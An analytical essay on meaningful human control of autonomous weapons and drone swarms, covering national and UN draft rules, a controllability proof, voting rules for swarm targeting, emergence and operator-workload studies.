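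The model uses a five-step scale. At the top, a human selects and attacks every target. On the second step, software suggests targets and a human chooses among them. On the third, a human must approve each attack, and on the fourth, a human can veto an attack. On the last, humans have no role after activation. The top two steps are the default, but states may agree on exceptions. For instance, a ship's gun that shoots down missiles could operate under a human veto because it fires at objects rather than people and has very little time to respond.

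The fifth step is unacceptable unless the area and time are so limited that the commander is really making the targeting decisions. The 20 drones operate at this step when their link fails, and 10 square kilometres for 30 minutes is hardly a narrow limit. They would break the rule even if they hit only military radars. Under the tracking account, the same flight could count as being under meaningful human control if it took place in a suitable desert.

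The main objection is that the human who serves as the fail-safe can also fail. The Patriot crews of 2003 had the authority to hold their fire but still shot down friendly aircraft. Defenders of the model ask for displays that explain why the software proposes a target, and for training in how the software fails. The experiment with West Point cadets offers some evidence that education helps, but neither measure gives an operator more than two seconds per request. Taking the model seriously would mean limiting how many drones one person may supervise. Its defenders could accept that limit, but an army that expects to face larger swarms probably would not.

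### Control by the whole organisation

Merel Ekelhof thinks people debating human control have focused on the wrong person. Her 2018 article *Autonomous weapons*, on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes an F-16 pilot sent to bomb a military compound on a cloudy, rainy night. Before take-off, other people choose the compound, check that it is a lawful target, estimate the harm to civilians and select GPS-guided bombs. Once the pilot is within range, the aircraft's computer suggests when to release the bombs. The pilot presses the switch without seeing the target or making a legal assessment.

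The pilot is in the loop but looks uncomfortably like the person with the light bulb. Ekelhof concludes that control is spread over the many people who set objectives, approve targets and decide on restrictions, so the useful question is whether the military organisation controls its critical decisions. One could instead conclude that ordinary air forces lack meaningful human control.

This view has practical support. CNA (2018), a study drawing on recent battlefield experience, found that a narrow focus on the trigger pull would not adequately protect civilians, and recommended safeguards throughout policy, testing and targeting. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, argues that states could lawfully use weapons without direct human input in many situations if they followed steps like NATO's and humans still decided when and how to use each weapon. Developers also have some control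 over an attack, through the displays they design. Trabucco notes that an operator may react differently to a display showing a 95 per cent chance that a target is hostile than to one showing a 5 per cent chance that it isn't.

Spreading control over so many people could leave nobody with enough of it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers and commanders who each did their part in a process that still failed. They criticise Roorda by arguing that a procedure can require a commander to understand a weapon's software, its weaknesses and the battlefield, but can't ensure that the commander does. Planning also works better for a compound than for a search, because the compound will be in the same place when the bombs arrive, whereas the drones may find radars and people that no planner knew about.

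Ekelhof can reply that she is describing how armies work, not claiming that every such arrangement is good enough. She still thinks meaningful human control is useful as a threshold if people apply it to the whole process. Combined with tracing, her view would require at least one person in the organisation to understand how the parts fit together and accept responsibility for the result. In the example, that person might be the commander, but only if the developer's test results reach the commander before the drones take off.

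### From control to command

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) want to replace the word "control". They argue that control implies constant supervision, which defeats the purpose of an autonomous machine and depends on a radio link that the enemy will try to jam. They base their alternative on mission command, which developed in the Prussian army. A commander explains the purpose of an operation, the desired result and the limits, and subordinates decide how to achieve that result within those limits. Armies call this use of judgement within the commander's intent "disciplined initiative".

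In the paper's example, an uncrewed ground vehicle is carrying a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses a concealed route and orders the vehicle to report with a recommendation if changing route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle tries to report, but the message doesn't get through. It takes the detour anyway because the overall aim is to save the soldier, and the commander approves once contact returns.

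The same initiative could be alarming in a weapon. An ambulance that exceeds its instructions risks a delay or a breakdown with one patient on board. Suppose instead that the 20 drones lose their link and detect a radar just outside their 10 square kilometres. Attacking it would serve the commander's intent, but would also take the drones over people whose safety nobody had considered. A human subordinate who crossed the same boundary could at least understand why it was there, and be punished for crossing it.

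Hepworth and colleagues admit that machines can't share the mutual trust on which mission command relies, and that nobody can yet properly measure whether a human and a machine understand a mission in the same way. They argue that commanders can still develop justified confidence in a machine through testing and joint training, and should delegate only within certified limits. This is reasonable if the limits are firm. But forbidding a weapon to cross fixed limits is much closer to the older idea of control through area, time and target type than the new name suggests.

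Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, used the term earlier and put more weight on what happens before launch. She borrows from medicine, where patients can write an advance care directive on how doctors should treat them if they can no longer decide for themselves. A commander could likewise approve an "advance control directive" after working through the weapon's likely decisions in a simulation slowed to the speed of human thought. For a swarm, testers would run many simulated missions at high speed and show commanders the range of results. The commander would then have considered the aid post and the weather radar before the drones encountered them. Devitt leaves open whether anyone can predict an autonomous system well enough for such a directive to cover what it will do.

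## How states have written human control into policy and draft rules

Governments have to decide how much human control is enough when they write rules for their own forces or negotiate international rules. Most have chosen wording that doesn't specify how much is required.

The best-known national rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012. Sari (2026) still cites the January 2023 revision. The directive requires engineers to design autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The word "appropriate" sets no minimum, and the Pentagon decides what is appropriate. Requiring judgment is weaker than requiring control, because a commander can think carefully about an attack at launch but be unable to stop it later. Judgment "over the use of force" also need not cover each target. And because the requirement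 concerns design, a weapon can meet it even if its operators never exercise the judgment it allows.

Other parts of the directive are firmer, such as its rule for attacks that a weapon can't complete as intended. Senior officials must also review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. But these are the Pentagon's own rules, and the board Hegseth created in January can waive them.

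In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, China instead listed five characteristics of an unacceptable autonomous weapon: it is lethal, no human controls any part of its task, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills regardless of conditions and targets, and it learns by itself in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon needs all five to count, an off switch is enough to make it acceptable. Few armies would want a weapon with all five, so banning such weapons would restrict them very little. In 2021 Human Rights Watch listed China among the states calling for new law, but "on use only", which would leave states free to develop the weapons.

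### What the main parties want

For more than a decade, states have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block a rule. At the CCW's five-yearly review conference in 2021, most states wanted to negotiate a treaty. Human Rights Watch mainly blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel for preventing it.

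Russia still sees no convincing case for new restrictions. In September 2026 its delegate agreed that humans must control autonomous weapons but wanted each state to choose how, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of preparatory talks. Turkey joined the consensus that month only after stating for the record that references to control create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control, according to a United Nations transcript. Turkey also opposes treating the talks as a step towards a treaty.

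In the United Nations transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the British delegate argues that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that keep an attack lawful. A boundary programmed into a drone, for example, restricts the drone even when nobody is watching it. In the delegate's view, humans must still make the legal judgement.

The ICRC wants a treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users can't predict, and those that target people. Users of other autonomous weapons would have to limit where and for how long the weapons operate, and what they target. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes allowing attacks only on things that are military by nature, such as tanks and military radars. A civilian bus can become a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but it may be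 carrying civilians again by the time a drone finds it.

The ICRC's delegate said the law requires humans to control the weapon's effects in a specific attack, but may not require them to control the weapon itself directly. Britain and the ICRC therefore agree on more than people might expect from their reputations. They differ mainly over whether existing law is specific enough.

### One text from December to September

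The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts spent three years drafting "elements of an instrument", a list of possible provisions for a future agreement. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised the draft after each round of talks. In the version of 18 December 2025 (GGE on LAWS, *Rolling text*, 2025), states provisionally agreed that keeping the use and effects of autonomous weapons lawful requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

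"Context-appropriate" is as flexible as the Pentagon's "appropriate", but the December draft also listed measures that states "should" take. They should limit the types of target, duration, area and number of attacks a weapon can make by itself, and prevent it from substantially changing its own mission without human intervention. They should restrict its use to military objects, and they should be able to deactivate it in time "and/or" build in a way for it to deactivate or destroy itself. A separate clause prohibited using a weapon whose effects people can't anticipate and limit as the law requires.

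The table shows how three provisions changed.

| Provision | December 2025 draft | July 2026 draft | Final report, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Human judgement and control", not necessarily constant or direct | "Control and human judgment", exercised directly or indirectly |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability | None of the four | All four | None of the four |
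| Making, acquiring and transferring weapons that nobody can use lawfully | States "shall refrain", with narrow exceptions | Included | Deleted |

The July draft left out the adjective "context-appropriate", though a separate paragraph still tied the human role to context. It also left out the restriction to military objects, and the ICRC complained about the omission. In August the chair suggested reversing the order of the two nouns, and states spent much of the group's final week arguing about this.

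Israel's delegate said that "human judgment and control", as a single concept, could suggest that a person must control the weapon throughout its operation. Pakistan had the opposite fear, that if "human" applied only to "judgment", somebody might read the phrase as allowing a machine to control itself. Finland's delegate gave this fear some support the same afternoon by remarking that a weapon's "onboard intelligence and self-control" can abort an attack after humans no longer can.

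The chair's suggestion also allowed humans to exercise control "directly or indirectly, provided they determine" from the attack's expected effects that it will be lawful. Pakistan objected that a commander could satisfy the rule by making this determination in good faith, however little control they had over the weapon afterwards. Norway added that the law requires attackers to take constant care and sometimes to reassess. If the commander of the 20 drones agrees to a ceasefire in the tenth minute, a determination made before launch is out of date. Israel disliked the same clause because it might require a human determination for every use.

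Hours before the group adopted its report, the chair recorded his understanding that its definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what a system can do, not what its designers built it for. Anduril's Altius would presumably meet the definition because it can carry out a whole attack, even though it leaves the final decision to an operator.

The chair also distinguished between a specific group of targets that planners have chosen, such as a particular formation, and a category from which the weapon selects targets. A weapon that selects within a category falls under the definition. The 20 drones hunting for radars therefore count as autonomous, while a swarm sent against one identified tank formation apparently may not. The chair's explanation would settle many disputes about how to describe a weapon, but if the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives, people can still disagree about whether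 they are the same formation.

### The words that disappeared

During the last week, a delegate from Nottingham University offered definitions of the four technical terms in the July draft. A weapon is predictable if people can anticipate its behaviour in foreseeable conditions. Its reliability is the probability that it functions correctly. It is traceable if someone can reconstruct its inputs, outputs and behaviour from records, and explainable if people can understand them.

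Observers of the 20 drones disagree partly because they lack information, and these properties would make much of that disagreement easier to settle. If the drones are predictable, their commander can know before launch that they may dive at a weather radar. A reliability figure shows how often to expect such mistakes. If a drone breaks off its dive beside the clinic, an investigator can use a log to reconstruct what happened, and an explanation would show whether the software recognised the clinic or lost track of the radar.

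Mexico, Peru and Ukraine defended the terms. Ukraine's delegate called predictability and reliability "ordinary common sense", since any responsible user would want them. Australia and Singapore wanted a qualifier such as "adequately", because no weapon is perfectly predictable. Britain proposed dropping "traceable" because it thought the word overlapped with "explainable", according to another United Nations transcript.

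On 3 September the chair circulated a revision that kept "traceable" and dropped "explainable". Britain had suggested keeping "explainable" and dropping "traceable". The chair acknowledged that some states didn't regard the terms as agreed concepts in the law of war. Chile and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots objected to the removal of "explainable". The final report the group adopted left out the other three terms as well.

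Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text, but doesn't say which of them objected to which word. Austria's delegate blamed "a few delegations" for fundamental last-minute changes. A week later, the chair told the preparatory meeting that the report still requires people to be able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances. That covers part of what "predictable" meant, but it is much less useful to an investigator who needs records.

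Human Rights Watch lists other cuts, including references to the weapon's design and development and to ethical considerations. It also says that the final report covers only international humanitarian law, while earlier drafts referred to international law in general. The chair's summary uses the slightly broader phrase "international law applicable in armed conflict", which the United States had proposed. Norway's delegate thought this wording would still include human rights law wherever it applies in war.

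According to a United Nations transcript, the chair said he deleted the paragraph on making and transferring unlawful weapons because some states wouldn't accept "shall", which they thought sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that states already have. France later listed four more subjects that the report left out: legal reviews of modified weapons, limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission, the technical characteristics of tests and evaluations, and how to put accountability into practice. The United States had said during the talks that it could not accept the clause on modified weapons. Without a legal review of modifications, a software update could change what a drone recognises as a radar after lawyers had approved the drone.

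Belgium had noticed a related problem in one version, which allowed a weapon to change its mission substantially if "a human" authorised it. Belgium's delegate pointed out that this human might work for the manufacturer. A developer could then make a decision that the commander thought belonged to the army.

### Twenty drones under three rules

Whether the 20 drones pass depends on which rule is applied. The table shows how the same flight fares under the Pentagon's directive, China's five characteristics and the December 2025 draft.

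| Part of the flight | Pentagon directive | China's five characteristics | December 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| The commander sets the area, duration and target type | Evidence of human judgement | Evidence of human control | Meets most of the measures on limits |
| The link fails, and nobody can stop the drones for 25 minutes | Acceptable if the Pentagon considers the earlier judgement sufficient | Resembles one characteristic, but the drones lack others | Acceptable if they deactivate themselves |
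| A drone dives at a weather radar | A failure, but not proof that the design left too little room for judgement | Not killing regardless of targets, since the drones attack only certain emitters | Not a military object, and perhaps not an effect anyone anticipated |
| Result | Probably passes | Passes | Probably fails over the village |

Under the Pentagon's directive, the drones pass if officials reviewed and tested them properly and think that choosing the area, duration and target type involves enough human judgement. They pass China's test easily, because they search for a particular kind of object and don't learn during the flight. They would therefore lack at least two of the five characteristics even if the commander had allowed them three hours over a city.

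The December draft is harder to satisfy because the drones' target profile can't distinguish a military radar from a civilian one. A commander who released them over a village without checking for other antennas could hardly have anticipated and limited their effects. The same drones could meet the draft's requirements over a desert where every radar is military. The lost link doesn't rule them out, because the words "and/or" allow a timer to replace the power to call the drones back.

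Norway proposed that humans must retain the capacity to put their judgements into effect, including when circumstances change, but said this did not mean constant direct control. The drones would fail this requirement as soon as a ceasefire or surrender called for a new decision, even over the desert. In response to a similar Irish proposal, Singapore said that an air-defence system may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, which leaves no time for a person to intervene. This is a good reason to exempt a ship's gun, but it gives little support for exempting drones that search for half an hour, since a person has more time to intervene.

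### A mandate to "elaborate"

The expert group's report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3) went to the CCW's review conference in Geneva in November 2026. By then, 76 states supported negotiations on binding rules, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) set out campaigners' demand for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol, a binding addition to the convention.

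The conference opened on 16 November and ended in the early hours of 21 November. It gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol or something weaker. Some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", and the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The United States and Russia opposed binding rules.

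Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" (A News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The UN secretary-general had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had voted in October for a UN resolution calling for negotiations. The new mandate is progress compared with 2021, when the conference gave experts ten days to consider "possible measures". But the states that opposed a treaty can still block one in 2028.

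### Who decides whether control is sufficient?

Vague wording made this progress possible, because under a consensus rule, states that disagree about control can adopt only text that each can interpret in its own way. Flexible wording also suits the subject, because no single limit on time or area would make sense for both a ship's gun and a drone over a village. Ukraine's delegate said that leaving control undefined can be a deliberate strategy, as long as states do it "with our eyes open".

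The danger is that each state will judge for itself whether it has enough control. China's delegate objected to the phrase "responsible chain of command" because, he said, countries understand "responsible" differently and legal obligations are internal affairs for which there can be no uniform standard. Russia wants to leave the forms of control to states, which would have the same effect. Sri Lanka complained that the words "as feasible", which the chair added in September, would let an army treat human control as impractical whenever the fighting became intense. Austria warned of "a myriad of national approaches".

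The ICRC accepts that the right area and duration for using an autonomous weapon will vary, and its proposed measures contain no figures for either, but it wants every user to apply all of the measures. Israel, Canada and Australia regard them as examples from which a state can choose. This disagreement matters more than the order of "control" and "judgment". If the measures were compulsory, the commander of the 20 drones would have to state an area, a duration and a type of target, and other states could object that 10 square kilometres was too much. If they are optional, the commander's government can point to whichever measure it took and declare the drones under control.

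Even if the measures were compulsory, other states would need evidence to tell whether the drones had kept to the stated limits. The references the group removed include the one to traceability, which might have led armies to keep the necessary logs.

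## Swarms: controlling the group without controlling each member

When a government says its 20 drones are under control, it may mean only that someone can direct the group. That can be true even if no one can direct any particular drone.

### Many drones or a swarm?

Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) calls "swarm" one of the most overused words of the war in Ukraine, and people routinely apply it to mass attacks by Russian Shahed drones. UNIDIR's *Robotic Swarms* allows a swarm to have as few as two members, but they must coordinate their actions to achieve a shared goal. Verbruggen's *The Question of Swarms Control* (2019) suggests the term "proto-swarm" for an attack by many drones that don't coordinate with one another.

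In June 2025 Ukraine sent about 100 small drones against Russian airbases in Operation Spider's Web. Each drone reportedly had its own pilot (Burak Oktenli, *Whose Decision Was It?*, Lieber Institute, 2026). People coordinated the attack, so the drones weren't a swarm. Britain's Brimstone anti-tank missile, which is more than 20 years old, comes closer to being one. When a crew fires several, the first attacks the most important target and the second attacks the next most important (*Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, The Straits Times).

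The robotics researchers Vega and Nowzari (2025), in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, set stricter conditions. They point out that defining a swarm as any group that cooperates on a task would include a basketball team. They require several similar members that sense and act for themselves, influence one another, produce a recognisable group behaviour, and have no leader or outside controller. A flock of starlings meets these conditions, but a light show in which 400 drones form the shape of a bird does not, because the drones follow a plan from outside. The 20 drones in the earlier example count as a swarm for UNIDIR, but perhaps not for Vega and Nowzari, who exclude robots that know the group's goal and work towards it together.

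Vega and Nowzari also argue that whether something is a swarm depends on the observer. They imagine six equally spaced objects moving in a circle. These could be parts of one rotating machine, objects that the same outside force carries round, or robots, each of which turns one way when it sees another robot and the other way when it doesn't. An observer who sees only the paths can't tell which. Vega and Nowzari conclude that the concept of a swarm is ultimately subjective, but their example shows only that observers can disagree when they don't know what is inside the objects. If the observers had the program and agreed on the conditions for being a swarm, they could check whether the objects met them.

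### Four ways to organise a swarm

Scharre's *Commanding the Swarm* (2015) distinguishes four ways of organising a swarm. The table combines his account of their strengths and weaknesses with Verbruggen's.

| Organisation | Who shares out the tasks | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central control | One planner gives every drone its task | Finds a good enough plan quickly | Needs a lot of communication and fails with the planner |
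| Leaders and followers | Leaders direct small groups and may have leaders above them | Divides up the planning | Orders take time to travel down, and losing a leader disrupts its group |
| Consensus | The drones vote or bid for tasks | Needs less communication and has no single point of failure | Each drone decides from local information |
| Local rules | Nobody: each drone reacts to its neighbours | Can work without radio, so jamming has little effect | Hardest to predict |

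Many roboticists don't regard a centrally controlled group as a swarm. Armies can mix methods of control. Scharre suggests that one person could set a swarm's goals while another approves any use of force.

Verbruggen describes four ways for a person to influence a swarm during a mission. An operator can choose a pre-programmed behaviour, change a setting such as the minimum distance between members, steer one member that the others respond to, or place virtual signals that attract or repel members. The last three methods change the group's behaviour indirectly, by acting on the members or their surroundings.

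Verbruggen expects that operators in battle will mostly choose from a "playbook" of behaviours. But a playbook reflects its designers' intentions, which may differ from the operator's.

### Two drones and one command

A small proof shows how someone can control a group but not its members. Suppose two drones fly along a straight line, and an operator broadcasts a single speed, u, that both obey. If x₁ and x₂ are their positions, then:

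dx₁/dt = u

dx₂/dt = u

To test whether a system is controllable, engineers first write its rate of change as A times its current state plus B times the command. Here A is a matrix of zeros, because the drones' positions don't affect their speeds. B is a column of two ones, because both drones respond equally to the command. The controllability matrix puts B and A times B side by side, so both of its rows are (1, 0).

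The rank of this matrix is the number of independent quantities that the operator can steer. Two identical rows give a rank of 1, and the operator would need a rank of 2 to put each drone wherever they wanted. The average position, m = (x₁ + x₂)/2, and the gap, d = x₂ − x₁, show what the operator can and can't change:

dm/dt = (u + u)/2 = u

dd/dt = u − u = 0

The operator can move the two drones' average position anywhere but cannot change the distance between them. Suppose the first drone is at 0 metres and the second at 100, with a radar at 500 metres and a clinic at 600. The operator cannot move the first drone over the radar without moving the second over the clinic.

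The pair's average position is therefore under control, but the two drones individually are not. An officer who says the group is under control and one who says its members are not can agree on every fact, so their disagreement is a clear case of dependence on description. Controlling the average does little to protect the patients in the clinic, because the danger to them depends on where each drone is.

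The result also holds for larger groups. In *Steering a Particle Swarm Using Global Inputs and Swarm Statistics*, Shahrokhi, Lin and colleagues (2017) proved it for particles pushed by a common force. Each particle has a position and a velocity along each axis, so 20 particles on a flat surface have 80 quantities to control. A common command controls only four of them independently, enough for the operator to steer the group's average position and velocity along both axes. This can still be useful. The researchers got 100 small robots, which all moved toward a light, to push an object to a goal.

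Differences between the members give an operator more control, up to a point. *Swarm Control of Magnetically Actuated Millirobots* (2021) reports that an operator can steer two magnetic robots of different lengths to separate positions, because they respond differently to the same signal. But the paper implies that with 20 such robots, the operator could still control only four of their 40 degrees of freedom.

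The proof doesn't rule out steering military drones one by one, because they can receive separate commands. But UNIDIR thinks that controlling each member directly would be counterproductive and most likely impossible. As one alternative, it describes broadcasting a goal to the whole group and letting each robot decide how to carry it out. The drones' software can then change the gap between them, and the operator doesn't choose where each drone goes.

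People may even steer a swarm better when they can't see its members. In an online game, Shahrokhi and colleagues asked players to use 100 particles to push an object to a goal. Players who saw only the particles' average position finished faster than those who saw every particle. Some testers found it overwhelming to follow all 100. Showing only the average might help an operator steer a swarm, but it would hide a single drone over a clinic. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a study of drone swarms in disaster response, Longo (2026) similarly warns that design choices affect what operators can notice.

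### Five drones, one decision

When drones classify the same object differently, the swarm needs a composition rule to combine their readings into one decision. Oktenli describes three patterns he sees in the war in Ukraine. Some small groups engage only when each member's reading passes its own threshold. Some larger operations succeed if enough drones reach their targets, even when many are lost. In other groups, one element leads and the rest follow.

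Oktenli gives no figures, and counting how many drones arrive is different from counting how many agree about a target. But a simple calculation shows how much a composition rule can matter. Suppose five drones look at a civilian object, each has a 5 per cent chance of mistaking it for a target, and one drone's mistake doesn't affect the chance of another's.

If any one drone's reading is enough to start an attack, the object is safe only when all five are right. The chance of that is 0.95⁵, or 77.4 per cent, which leaves a 22.6 per cent chance of a wrongful attack. If a leader decides alone, the chance is 5 per cent. If at least three drones must agree, we add the chances of exactly three, four and five errors:

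10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012, or 0.12 per cent

The table adds a rule that requires all five drones to agree. It also shows how often the group would miss a real target, assuming that each drone fails to recognise 5 per cent of real targets.

| Composition rule | Chance of attacking the civilian object | Chance of missing a real target |
|---|---|---|
| Any one drone suffices | 22.6% | 0.00003% |
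| The leader decides | 5% | 5% |
| Three of five must agree | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| All five must agree | 0.00003% | 22.6% |

The drones are equally accurate in every row. An inspector who tested one drone and found a 5 per cent error rate still would not know whether the group attacks a civilian object about once in four or five encounters or once in three million. Requiring all five to agree protects civilians best, but it also makes the group miss more than a fifth of real targets, so an army has a reason to choose a looser rule.

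### When all five are wrong together

The protection from voting depends on the drones' errors being independent. Suppose instead that all five drones rely on one shared picture of the area, which has a 5 per cent chance of marking a clinic as a headquarters. If they accept the picture without checking it, they will all be right or all wrong, and the chance of attacking the clinic will be 5 per cent under every rule in the table.

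Even a small risk of a shared error greatly weakens the protection. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the picture misleads all five drones, and that their errors are otherwise independent. The chance that a majority is wrong is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0012, or about 1.1 per cent. This is nearly ten times the earlier figure of 0.12 per cent, although each drone's independent error rate is unchanged.

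The 20 drones would have this problem even if no enemy were deceiving them. They all carry the same target profile, so if one mistakes the weather radar for a military one, the others probably will too, and nearly all of them would vote the wrong way.

An enemy could also create shared errors deliberately. Oktenli describes an adversary who distorts a swarm's picture of its surroundings over several weeks. The swarm's records would still look consistent, because they show what the drones detected but can't show whether it was true. An investigator would need to know where the drones' information came from before treating their agreement as evidence.

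A leader can spread errors in a similar way, since every follower inherits them. The Straits Times describes a related weakness in the Russian V2U drone. The colour of each drone's wings reportedly shows its place in the order of attack. If a drone loses sight of the one ahead, it may attack out of turn, and those behind may follow it.

### Does emergence only measure ignorance?

Swarms that follow local rules can produce patterns that no member's program describes. Researchers call this emergence, and they disagree about whether it is a property of the swarm or of the person watching. In 1999 Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, proposed a test with three conditions:

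- Design: a designer specifies local interactions between the parts, such as "steer towards your neighbours".
- Observation: an observer who fully knows the design describes what the whole system does, such as "the flock divides around an obstacle and joins up again".
- Surprise: the observer can't easily see how the local rules lead to the overall behaviour, and is surprised by it.

One of their examples is Langton's ant, which moves over a grid of black and white squares. When it lands on a black square, it paints the square white and turns left. When it lands on a white square, it paints the square black and turns right. After thousands of moves, the ant starts to build a "highway", a repeating pattern that extends indefinitely. The highway counts as emergent because it isn't written into the rules and it surprises people who know them. If a robot follows walls because it has one program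 for seeking walls and another for avoiding obstacles, its wall-following doesn't count as emergent, since an observer who knows both programs can easily predict it.

Simulated flocking is a harder case. It seemed clearly emergent when a researcher first produced it from three steering rules in 1987. Although the simulation hasn't changed, Ronald and colleagues say flocking may no longer count as emergent, because observers have got used to it.

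This invites the objection that the test measures the observer's ignorance. The roboticist Ronald Arkin had asked whether such surprises come merely from a poor analysis of the parts and how they interact. *The Machine as Data* (2015) criticizes the test for relying on surprise without resolving this question. *On Complexity and Emergence* instead offers a definition that applies whether or not the observer is still surprised. In their formal classification, Vega and Nowzari ask whether each member's movement depends on what the others do, which is a fact about the swarm even if an outsider can't see it.

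The objection would hold against a definition of emergence, but Ronald and colleagues offered a test. Their observer knows every rule and lacks only an easy way to work out what the rules will produce. Sharing the code would end many disputes that depend on information, but it might not end this one, because even the developer may have to run the swarm to find out what it does. If nobody predicted a swarm's behaviour before launch, it matters little to a commander that someone could have done so in principle.

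Testing can make surprises manageable. In *Surprise versus unsurprise*, Ronald and Sipper (2001) imagine a cleaning robot whose program comes from simulated evolution. Its engineer can't fully explain how it works but knows from tests that it picks up 72 per cent of the rubbish. They call this "unsurprising surprise", and argue that only extremely rigorous testing can justify confidence in such a machine. For a weapon, an overall success rate wouldn't be enough, because what it does when it fails also matters.

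Swarms are especially hard to test. Verbruggen explains that engineers can check that every member meets its specification without learning how the group will behave. The number of possible combinations of the members' states also grows very quickly as the swarm gets larger. If each drone could be in only ten different states, 20 drones would have 10²⁰ combinations, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need about 3,000 years. Most tests have taken place in simulations or laboratories, without the wind, noise and faults that make real swarms less predictable. Verbruggen adds that researchers may yet find ways to verify swarms, because the problem isn't unsolvable in principle.

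Hälterlein (2025) argues in *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming* that neither a human on the loop nor pre-programming can eliminate the risk that a swarm attacks something unintended. That is probably right, but people don't demand zero risk from other weapons. A swarm can also stay within the commander's limits on area and time, however it arranges itself, as long as each drone obeys those limits regardless of what its neighbours do.

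### One commander and a hundred robots

The best evidence on how many robots one person can direct comes from OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Earlier work had suggested a low limit. Julie Adams, who led the workload study, told IEEE Spectrum that an operator's workload rose with the number of ground robots, which often reduced overall performance. Shahrokhi and colleagues cite a study in which the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight robots.

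OFFSET avoided this limit by having the commander direct groups of vehicles. In the final exercise, at a US Army training site in November 2021, a commander wearing a virtual-reality headset chose tactics such as inspecting the outside of a building. Software could then select suitable vehicles nearby, and each vehicle planned its own route. Adams, quoted in engineers.scot's *swarm of more than 100 drones controlled by one person* (2024), compared the commander to a quarterback who picks a play and makes small adjustments.

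Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* On one shift, the commander deployed 74 different vehicles in 35 minutes. An algorithm estimated the commanders' workload every five seconds from measurements such as heart rate and speech. Over 12 shifts, it produced 12,181 usable estimates and classed 377 of them, about 3 per cent, as overload.

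These moments of overload came in clusters. Eight of the 12 shifts included some overload, and 127 of the 377 cases occurred on the day important visitors came to watch. More than half of that day's cases fell during the visitors' 35-minute stay, and one spell lasted at least two minutes. An average of 3 per cent could therefore be misleading for combat, where overload is most likely when decisions matter most.

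The study had only two commanders, both from the team that built the system. It also didn't measure their visual workload, and used average values from a model instead. This is a serious gap because commanders do the task in a headset, and one of the two rated visual work as the largest part of the load.

Identification was also easier for the robots than it would be for weapons. Printed markers stood in for fighters, civilians and explosives, and the robots looked up each marker's number to identify it. OFFSET showed that one trained person can send about 100 robots around a town and complete a mission, but it didn't test whether that person could judge 100 possible attacks.

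### When it is better to wait

Intervening more often can reduce an operator's control over a swarm. After a command, the swarm needs time to coordinate and take up new positions. If the operator sends another command while it is still rearranging itself, that command may have the opposite of the intended effect. In Verbruggen's example, repeatedly ordering a partly broken-up swarm to join together can break it up further, when waiting would have let it recover.

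Robotics researchers call this "neglect benevolence", because the swarm benefits when the operator leaves it alone. Similarly, a person in a shower with slow pipes gets scalded if they keep turning up the hot tap before the hot water arrives.

Knowing when to wait is difficult because operators struggle to tell what state a swarm is in. They often judge by its appearance, which doesn't always show how well it is doing. Scharre argues that operators need training to recognize when intervening will help and when it will make things worse. Verbruggen suggests that swarms may not suit tasks that require constant control or quick decisions, which would rule out many military uses.

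This affects how useful a veto is. If the link to the 20 drones holds and the operator sees one approaching the clinic, an order to regroup might send several others past the clinic while the swarm rearranges itself. An order for every drone to break off should be safer, provided each can obey it without coordinating with the rest. Some researchers Verbruggen cites doubt that an operator could always abort the mission of a swarm that had begun to behave dangerously. That worry seems strongest where a person can influence the members only indirectly.

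### What Ukrainian units are using

Ukraine puts several drones under one operator mainly because it is short of people. Even a small drone can need up to six people to fly and maintain it, according to The Straits Times. *One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian unit, puts a raid by five bombers under a single pilot.

Most of the Ukrainian systems in use automate the flight and leave the choice of target to a person. Pasika, made by Sine Engineering, lets drones find their way to an area and circle there, communicating by radio, until an operator tells them which targets to strike. A National Guard operator said it had been very effective against massed Russian assaults that might have moved too fast for individual drones to stop. Swarmer reportedly had its first success in September 2025, when a single operator controlling one scout and two bombers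 used the scout to find a target, which the bombers then attacked automatically. AFP says that in another version, human pilots take over for the attack.

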